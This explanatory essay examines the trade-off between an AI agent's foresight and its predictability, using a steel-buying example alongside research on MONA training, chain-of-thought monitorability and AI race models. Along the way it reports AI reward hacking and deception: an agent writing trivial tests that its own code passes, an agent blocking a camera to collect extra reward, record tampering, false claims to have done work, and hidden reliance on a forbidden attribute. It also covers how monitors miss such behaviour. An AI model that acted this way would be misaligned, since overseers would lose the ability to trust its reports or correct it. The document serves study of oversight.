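If $\alpha$ is below 1, the manager acts as if production were cheaper than it is and produces more, and the rival's manager, expecting this extra supply, produces less.

Suppose two manufacturers sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 40 to make. An owner can let its agent maximise profit or announce a rule with a lower $\alpha$.

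| | Price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither announces a rule | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A does ($\alpha$ = 0.625) | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both do ($\alpha$ = 0.7) | 52 | 288 | 288 |

Firm A gains by telling its agent to pursue something other than profit, because B can see the rule and adjusts to it. An agent free to reconsider can't produce this gain, since B knows the agent would cut its output if B expanded. Once B announces a rule too, both firms earn less than they did without rules, and their customers get a lower price. Neither firm gains by dropping its rule alone, because it would earn only 256 while the other kept to 0.7. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with somewhat different products compete on price, owners instead discourage sales, and both firms charge more and earn more.

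Commitments can also conflict. If the supplier's own agent can't sell below 580, the two agents will never agree, though a sale at any price between 500 and 600 would leave both firms better off. A known rule can help the other side, as the cautious firm's reorder level helps a supplier who learns it. A commitment also works only if rivals believe the firm will follow it. An agent's instructions are easy to change, so a firm might announce one rule and secretly use another unless outsiders can inspect what the agent runs on.

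The advantage here comes from a predictable limit, which doesn't require a short planning horizon. The bold firm could publish a ceiling of 520 euros a tonne and still let its agent plan a year ahead within it. Schelling's argument is a good reason to keep some of an agent's limits fixed and public, but a much weaker reason to keep an agent whose every order the staff can predict.

### How much foresight a chaotic world rewards

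Barak and Edelman's essay more directly challenges the idea that far-sighted agents win. It argues against the fear that AI systems will take over the world. Barak and Edelman think this fear depends on the claim that anyone who uses only AI with short-term goals will be at a severe disadvantage against competitors whose AI has long-term goals. They doubt this claim, and ask readers to imagine a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

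An AI adviser, in Barak and Edelman's sense, can justify each recommendation by something the executive can measure, such as the market share gained by selling a product at a loss. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that had no such justification and would succeed only if the firm kept to it. They doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, since boards already find it hard to tell whether a human chief executive has done well.

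Barak and Edelman also doubt that the strategy would be much better. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules of thumb a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to behave similarly, because they involve many people who are hard to predict. AI's advantage would then be largest at medium time horizons, and extra intelligence would add little beyond them.

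Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why better information can't push this range out very far. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $\delta_0$ doubles every $T_2$ months and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = T_2 \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose errors in a forecast of steel demand double every month, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 32 per cent. A firm that starts with an error of 1 per cent can forecast five months ahead. An agent with data ten times as accurate can forecast 8.3 months ahead, and one with data a hundred times as accurate 11.6 months. Each tenfold improvement adds 3.3 months, even if it is much harder to achieve than the last. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Even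 a superintelligence would eventually reach a limit, because measurements can't be perfectly exact.

Nobody has shown that steel markets are chaotic in this strict sense. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that chaos is harder to prove in messy systems than in textbook ones. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable even when its exact course isn't, though in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

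A long-range plan may need only the statistics. The bold firm's agent can't know in March what steel will cost in October, but it can know that prices jump every few years and that a second supplier is valuable when they do. Much long-range planning means acquiring things that are useful in many possible futures, such as money, spare capacity and technology. The agent can then revise the details each week as news comes in. Chaos therefore limits its ability to prepare for price jumps much less than its ability to predict the price in a particular month.

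Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. They cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if handling information were the key to long-range decisions, the executives should have come from the very top of the range. But boards also look for experience, nerve and persuasiveness, which a reasoning test measures badly, and the executives' pay suggests that their employers think their abilities matter. Edelman later conceded that this might be the essay's weakest point, but added that even if cleverer executives did better, advice from short-term AI might serve just as well.

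Some parts of Barak and Edelman's argument about training have held up better than others. They noted that if each step of a task carries some risk of a dead end, an agent that is rewarded only at the end will seldom get a useful signal from a long task. With a risk of 1 per cent per step, it gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and through 1,000 steps about four times in 100,000. They also wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. AI agents have improved a lot since then. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put that task length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These are mostly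 computing tasks with clear results, so success on them doesn't show that an AI could run a company for ten years, which is the sort of goal Barak and Edelman call long-term.

Even if they are right about chaos, their short-term AI isn't necessarily predictable. They count winning a chess game and designing a bridge as short-term goals, and their short-term AI includes systems that drive cars and trade on their own. Deep Blue had a short-term goal by this standard, and nobody could predict its moves. Suppose chaos makes it useless to plan more than five months ahead in the steel market. An agent that plans five months ahead would still confuse staff who plan one week ahead, and a firm that refused to use it would still pay more for steel. A cautious firm can benefit from the limit only if its staff, helped by systems they can follow, can plan almost that far ahead themselves.

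### Leaving most of the intelligence in tools

Barak and Edelman think people can get close to that limit, because they expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while a future language model might train on a trillion. A worker would need 500,000 years to take in that much (the essay says 5 million, which doesn't match its own figures). On these figures, what an agent learns on the job will add little to what it learned from text.

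Training a model to predict the next word doesn't reward planning. Barak and Edelman imagine a model that writes "blah" over and over. The first few repetitions would score badly, because nothing in the text leads up to them. After about ten, the next "blah" would be easy to predict, so a model that maximised its total score over a long passage might write this way despite the low early scores. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately on text that people had written.

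On this view, tools and agents specialise in different jobs, so Gwern's contest between them matters less. The cautious firm could use a very capable model to forecast prices, compare suppliers and draft contracts, then have a small program with fixed rules place the orders. The firm would get most of the benefit of the model's intelligence, and its staff would still know what the program could do.

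However, the small part may determine how the whole system behaves. To predict text about business, a model has to learn a lot about how events unfold over months and years. A little extra training, or just an instruction to plan for next year, may be enough to make the model use that knowledge. The firm could then have a far-sighted agent even though nearly all of the agent's training went into predicting words. Developers also no longer keep the two parts so separate. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter on AI agents from early 2026, leading models had already been trained in agentic abilities, and they made, followed and adapted plans. Barak and Edelman had hoped that engineers might also extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, but Edelman later said this would more likely than not be extremely hard.

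Competition could also push developers to train agents that care about outcomes further in the future. A firm can train a coding agent by having people judge its code without running it, or by running the code and rewarding good results. The second method may produce a better programmer, but it also rewards an agent that tampers with the records to make its results look good. If the firm discovers the tampering a month later and penalises it, the agent may learn to care about what people will discover in a month. Edelman considered whether firms would use such training anyway for fear of losing to rivals that did. He objected that their leaders would have to expect the tampering never to hurt profits, even though some of it would be discovered. That objection is fair if the harm shows up quickly, but a firm that expects to lose its customers this year may adopt the training before it learns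 whether tampering will hurt its profits.

### How much autonomy buyers grant

Buyers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude models, and on whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. The records are mostly from late 2025 and early 2026.

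The customers looked cautious. About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and when the researchers checked its labels they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower.

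According to The Decoder, *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 study by the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, IBM Research and others, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams already using agents in their work, and found that simple, tightly constrained systems under close human supervision still dominated. Practitioners most often named technical performance, including reliability, as their greatest difficulty. Security gave buyers another reason to limit their agents. In a 2025 test, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every agent failed at least once.

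But Claude Code's users grew less cautious with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without their approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may come from who kept using the tool, because the data cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was probably enthusiastic from the start.

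The longest turns also grew longer. Half of all turns lasted under about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, some of the caution in these figures will fade as users get to know agents that already exist.

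People were involved in 87 per cent of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This fits poorly with the argument that the cost of review should make buyers wary of agents whose work is hard to check. Some buyers seem to have kept the agent and checked less. That makes commercial sense if mistakes are easy to undo, as they often are in programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions.

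Meanwhile, large firms have been adopting agents quickly without much sign that it pays. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above 1 billion dollars were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. Perhaps reviews and corrections consumed the gains, as in the steel example. Perhaps the gains take longer than a year to appear, or firms that already benefited now benefit more, which a yes-or-no question can't show. Whatever the reason, firms evidently don't wait for profits across the industry before they copy one another. That weakens the hope that buyers will reject unpredictable agents as unprofitable. But McKinsey's figures don't separate agents that plan months ahead from those that do routine tasks such as sorting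 invoices.

If caution were a lasting preference, people would keep approving each step even after checking became easy and the agent had earned their trust. The closest test is Claude Code's experienced users, who approved fewer steps than beginners, though more than half of their sessions still involved approval for some steps. Programmers can run code before they release it, but Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take considerable effort. Buying steel a year ahead is also hard to check, since a firm can't try out a contract before signing it.

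## The case that better design can ease the conflict

A firm that finds its agent's plans hard to check may be able to choose a design that makes them easier to follow. If the agent learns only plans whose purpose a purchasing manager can understand, her staff should be able to follow it even when it plans a year ahead. The firm could also leave the agent's planning unrestricted but require a readable record of its reasoning. Researchers have tried both approaches, and both make foresight easier to manage, though both have drawbacks.

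### Borrowing the overseer's foresight

Myopic optimisation rewards each step of training for its immediate score, not for what follows from it. Used alone, it tends to produce a short-sighted agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, combines it with the foresight of an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

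Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. For an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, this has two parts, the reward for the action itself and the discounted rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

If high rewards in October tend to follow an odd purchase in March, training makes the purchase more likely, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA drops the second term and uses the overseer's judgement instead:

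$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

Suppose the bold firm's agent can place one of four orders in March. The table gives their effects in thousands of euros, without discounting. The later reward is what the firm's accounts will show, and the approval is the purchasing manager's guess.

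| Order | Immediate reward | Later reward | Approval | Total, ordinary training | Total, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overpriced lot that opens a second source | −2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| First of several small deals that together tie the firm to one supplier | −1 | 12 | 0 | 11 | −1 |
| Brilliant purchase that no buyer understands | −3 | 20 | 0 | 17 | −3 |

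Ordinary training ranks the brilliant purchase first and the small deals second, though the small deals only look good in the accounts and leave the firm trapped. MONA favours the second source and gives the agent no reason to learn either of the others. The agent doesn't learn the small deals because the manager saw nothing useful in the first one, so she didn't need to recognise them as a trap. For the same reason, the firm misses the brilliant purchase, which would have earned it 17,000 euros.

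Farquhar and colleagues also prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it can gain by influencing its present situation and present scores, but not later ones. It may know how to set a trap that pays off much later, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about how useful the present action is. The proof concerns only what training encourages, so an agent that developed a tendency toward long-range schemes elsewhere might keep it.

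A MONA agent can nevertheless outperform its overseer. Suppose the manager judges each order by how well she could carry on from there herself. An agent that always takes the order with the highest total will do at least as well as she would, because it improves on her choice at every step where it can. If her approval instead reflected the best possible continuation, the agent would find the best possible plan. Both results assume perfect training, but they show that the agent's foresight is limited only by how well the overseer can recognise a good step. She can usually recognise good steps better than she can think of them.

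### Agents that wrote their own tests

In their main language-model experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, and then wrote the program. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore make the second step easier by writing weak tests in the first.

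After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that its own program could easily pass. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received the same scores, but training didn't carry the reward for the program back to the tests. It wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list.

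The ordinary agent scored higher in training, but the MONA agent's programs did better on tests the researchers had kept hidden. On those tests the predictability tax was negative, since the more comprehensible agent also wrote better programs. A buyer who saw only the training scores would have picked the wrong agent. Design can give predictable agents an advantage that customers don't notice, and competition won't reward it until somebody runs the hidden tests or the programs start to fail.

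The result came from an unusual setup. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers gave it room to learn by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. For example, the agent could have written a program that listed the answers its tests expected, without any planning. The researchers suggest keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

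In another experiment, the agent had to assess invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time, so an agent that obeyed the rule could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The MONA agent came close to this. The ordinary agent scored higher, but its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality had not caught this reliance on it. A lender that trained its agent in the ordinary way would have an advantage over a law-abiding rival, and might not know why.

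### How long a horizon is safe

Under MONA an agent learns to look one step ahead, and under ordinary training it learns to look all the way to the end, but designers can choose any horizon in between. Farquhar and colleagues tested the range in a toy world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole, and the game ends when it sees a box go in. Each box earns a point and each move loses a hundredth of a point. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push both boxes into the hole and earn nearly twice as much.

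The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that always played as intended, then added random noise to imitate an overseer with poor judgement. With perfect approval, the agent that looked one step ahead played as intended. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often. With noisy approval, agents that looked only one step ahead often failed to get a box into the hole, and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even when the noise was large, an agent with the right horizon did well without blocking the camera.

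A poor overseer makes it tempting to lengthen the agent's horizon so that the work gets done, but a longer horizon also makes the harmful plan possible. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. In the grid, the harmful plan was comfortably longer than the useful one, and the researchers could see the length of both. Nobody knows how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes in a steel market. If it is shorter than the plans the firm wants, no horizon can allow those plans and still rule out the harmful one, so safety depends entirely on the overseer's approval.

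Approval can also do harm when it is very noisy, since agents that received no approval avoided the camera trick better than agents that received very noisy approval. The agents without approval did need a longer horizon to solve the task. The paper also describes a decision problem much like the hazard fork, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

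### Move 37

MONA's drawback is easiest to see in Go. In 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA. An overseer who took it for a blunder would have withheld approval, and the agent would never have learned to play it.

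AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, had the right goal, so a baffling move that led to wins had to be good. The table's last two orders both look good in the accounts, but only one is good for the firm, and the purchasing manager can't tell which. MONA loses the value of the good plans she can't understand, but it also prevents the damage from the bad ones. The net loss will be large in fields where success is easy to define and small, or even negative, where it isn't.

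The researchers did not recommend MONA for training the systems of early 2025, because they thought its drawbacks outweighed the danger. They advised developers to watch more closely for cheating first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose misbehaviour people can no longer reliably detect, and for special cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

Better design may not settle the conflict. The further an agent's abilities exceed its overseer's, the more its unapproved plans can harm the firm, but also the more they can earn. The earnings a firm gives up by using MONA are therefore likely to grow just when it has most reason to use it. A competitor that doesn't use MONA gets the brilliant plans immediately, while the damage from bad ones may take years to show up in its accounts.

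In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its own limit and the price it paid. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at a token price. They expected MONA, which let the agents learn from only one auction at a time, to keep them bidding up to their limits. The ordinary agents tried several forms of cooperation, but they also ended up bidding to their limits. The researchers blame the set-up, so it is still unclear whether myopic training prevents collusion. If it does, sellers will benefit, and the buyers who own the agents will have a financial reason to avoid it.

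### Where approval comes from

For many purposes, Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer who gives this approval predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on from there. The overseer could also ask a prediction market or commission a research team. Either would recognise more of the good plans but might miss an undesirable one. Approval can take weeks because it happens during training. The bold firm would pay for its manager's time during training and could then review the agent's orders more lightly, instead of paying for a two-hour review every time.

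Basing approval on results undoes the method, though it would take less work. In the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the resulting score as the approval, and nationality began to influence the decisions again. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the actual outcome and rewards it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

Long plans are also hard to judge in advance. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that there is no ground truth for checking whether a long-horizon plan is the best one, and that early errors compound at every later step. A manager's judgment of a year-long steel plan may therefore be closer to the noisy approval in the grid experiment than to the perfect approval.

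*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up by an independent researcher, begins to test approval that a machine learns from examples. It starts from the DeepMind team's released results for the grid world, in which the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and the MONA agent, with perfect approval, in none. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

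The best of the resulting agents never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. The original runs took about a million steps, but Heath trained this agent for 1,536 and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails at the job also has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might restore its ability or bring back the cheating.

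### Reading an agent's plans

MONA restricts which plans an agent learns. A firm that doesn't want to give up surprising, effective strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37 could instead let the agent plan freely and have staff read its plans before it acts. According to Vinge's principle, the staff can't predict what a cleverer agent will do. But they may not need to if its plan is in a form they can inspect.

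Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much this helps. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two agents, MuZero and Thinker, planned explicitly, trying out sequences of moves in a learned model of the puzzle before each move. A third, DRC, had no such model but behaved as if it planned, and a fourth, IMPALA, didn't plan.

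For each agent, the researchers trained a separate neural network to predict the agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current position and move, the network predicted MuZero correctly 40 per cent of the time. Adding the line of play that MuZero had explored most raised this to 87 per cent. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For the other two agents, the added input was internal activity rather than an explicit plan, and predictions improved only moderately.

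These figures are for a short horizon. If errors were independent, 87 per cent accuracy over five moves would mean about 97 per cent per move, and the network would get 50 moves in a row right only a quarter of the time. MuZero also plans again at every move, so it can depart from a plan someone has just read. A firm that reads its agent's yearly plan will therefore have to reread it regularly during the year.

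Chung and colleagues also tried predicting an agent's moves by running it in a simulated copy of the puzzle. For the two agents without explicit plans, this worked even better than reading the plans of the other two, because the simulation was almost perfect. The researchers then made accurate simulation harder, for instance by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves. This generally hurt predictions from simulation more than predictions from plans. An agent in a faulty simulation meets situations it has never seen and behaves strangely, but a plan can still show what the agent intends to do, even if the plan is based on a faulty picture of the world.

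But neither method was consistently more robust at predicting events, such as whether the agent would step on a particular square. Nobody can simulate the steel market nearly as well as Sokoban, so the bold firm would probably do better to read its agent's plans. The plans should help the staff predict the agent's next orders, but not necessarily how the year will turn out.

Thinker had readable plans and still solved the puzzles best of the four agents in this experiment, though explicit planning takes extra computation at every move. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of puzzle. A neural network read the plans after studying up to 50,000 of the agent's moves, while a purchasing manager would need the plan in words.

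### The monitorability tax

Agents built on language models do much of their planning in words. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and a second model can read this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a chain of thought written in French.

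*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, measures monitorability by multiplying two rates: the share of bad cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 95 per cent of the honest work scores 0.855. One that flags each case at random with even odds scores 0.25, and one that flags every case scores 0.

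The researchers have several ways to establish what the agent really did. They give it impossible programming tasks, so that if all the tests pass, it must have cheated. They also compare its behaviour with and without some influence. Suppose a model picks one of four answers 25 per cent of the time by itself, and 85 per cent of the time after a hint that a professor favours that answer. The hint accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, so a good monitor should find its influence in at least 71 per cent of the cases where the model chose that answer after the hint.

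Across 24 such test environments, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI therefore trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the computing power of the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability.

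A small model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this required a monitorability tax. The tax can also take the form of lower performance, because a developer who spent the same extra computation on longer reasoning by the large model would get a slightly more capable system, though one that is harder to monitor.

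The steel buyers might easily afford this tax. In the earlier example, the bold firm was 35 euros per order ahead once software cut the review to 20 minutes. It could spend almost all of that on extra reasoning and stay ahead, provided the monitor let no more bad orders through than the two-hour review did. If it instead sold millions of cheap answers a day, a large rise in computing costs could wipe out its profit. Small models that reason for longer may also be slower, and OpenAI's comparison leaves out the time customers spend waiting.

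OpenAI trained each model only once and tested ability only in mathematics, science and programming, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend. More importantly, a monitor of this kind mostly detects what an agent is doing now. The staff could use it to learn why the agent overpaid in March, but not to predict which orders it will place in July.

Still, far-sighted misconduct may be easier to spot than simple misconduct. Monitors clearly missed misbehaviour in one of Guan and colleagues' tests, where a tool had failed and the model only had to claim that it had done the work. A lie like that takes no reasoning, so there may be nothing for the monitor to read. A scheme with many steps probably forces the model to write down more of its reasoning.

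### Whether transparency lasts

When developers train a model to get right answers, any readability in its chain of thought is a by-product, and further training could remove it. OpenAI looked at two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early and didn't fall materially later. It warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small models through training on different kinds of problem. On the same 0-to-1 scale, monitorability rose by an average of 0.17 in the first 300 steps of training on instruction-following, but by only 0.06 with science. With mathematics, it rose by 0.11 and then lost some of that gain. Gains in ability didn't reliably come with gains in monitorability, and in some subjects the two moved in opposite directions.

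A developer can influence monitorability with a modest amount of extra training. When Xiong and colleagues added a late round of instruction-following practice, the larger model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without it. But they also found that letting models write at greater length during training could improve performance while holding back monitorability. A developer who selects training methods by performance alone may therefore choose a less transparent model without knowing it. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning, which concerned how long a model thinks after it has been trained. Harder tasks were also less monitorable, which is a bad sign for plans that stretch over a year.

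Both models were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Reid and colleagues raise a more general worry that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not persist. A firm that buys a far-sighted agent because the agent's reasoning is readable cannot be sure that next year's version will be as readable, and by then competition from rivals may make it hard not to upgrade.

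### Rewarding regularity, or leaving out the agent

Xiong and colleagues link the rise in monitorability partly to falling entropy, a measure of how varied a model's responses are. Other researchers have tried to reduce entropy on purpose. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023), train agents to maximise

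$$\text{reward} - k \times \text{entropy rate}$$

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per step about what happens next, and $k$ sets how much reward the designer will give up to reduce it. Suppose one steel supplier always saves the firm 400 euros per order, and another saves either 1,000 euros or nothing, with equal probability. The second saves 100 euros more on average but adds one bit of entropy per order. If $k$ is above 100 euros per bit, the agent picks the first supplier, and the firm gives up an average of 100 euros per order. When two suppliers are equally good, the agent can settle on one without reducing the firm's savings.

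This makes an agent regular, which isn't always what its staff need. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position adds no entropy of its own, but its opponents still can't foresee its moves. Low entropy is much more helpful to an observer who has seen the agent in similar situations than to one who has to understand a new and far-sighted plan.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, would keep AI's foresight without making it an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain what it observes and answers questions with explicit estimates of its uncertainty. It would be a tool that has no goals in the world and takes no actions in it. A purchasing manager could ask it how likely a steel shortage is by autumn.

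Gwern's objection to tools applies here too, since a rival can let a similar system act on its own forecasts, and the RAND estimate suggests that the temptation could be very large. Bengio and colleagues expect that some people will build agents despite the risks, and suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. The bold firm could then keep its far-sighted agent and state a limit on it in advance. But the firm would pay to run two systems where its rival runs one, and would lose every good order that the guardrail blocked by mistake.

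## The case for agreement among rivals

A guardrail puts a firm at a disadvantage only if its rivals can do without one. People who favour agreed limits accept that competition pushes firms towards far-sighted, less predictable agents. But they think each firm builds such agents mainly because it expects the others to, so a limit that binds them all could remove most of the pressure.

### Why racing teams skimp on safety

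The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

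A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when $e = 0$, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning rather than losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

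$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu$ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
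| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in most cases. Extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity $e$. With full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2.

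Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust through shared technology and joint projects, and favouring kinds of AI in which taking risks gains little. *Windfall clauses*, under which firms promise to share any enormous profits, would also make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies them with the same model. If an agreement relies on inspections, the result about information suggests that inspectors may do more good by reporting whether a rival keeps to the limits than by revealing how capable its systems are.

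The teams could also agree to be safe, which would leave both better off, though each would be tempted to break the agreement. If two bitter enemies race without knowing their capabilities, each can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both choose complete safety, each can expect 0.5. But if one secretly lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins two races in three and can expect 0.54, while the honest team can expect 0.33.

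Teams have no incentive to cheat if they are likely enough to be caught. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety earns nothing if customers find out. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, a team that does so against one careful rival gets two thirds of the market if undetected, instead of half, so cheating lowers its expected share once the chance of exposure exceeds one in four.

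Some people doubt that rivals face such a dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that states overestimate what they would gain by racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint may be in each side's own interest, and an agreement would need less policing. But the losing side may not see restraint as in its interest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

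Limiting an agent to plans that staff understand is a kind of safety in this sense if it reduces performance and prevents disasters. The steel buyers compete every year, and a firm that loses one year can recover. Repeated competition makes agreements easier to keep, because the honest firm can respond to cheating by dropping the limits on its own agent.

### Pricing the safety tax

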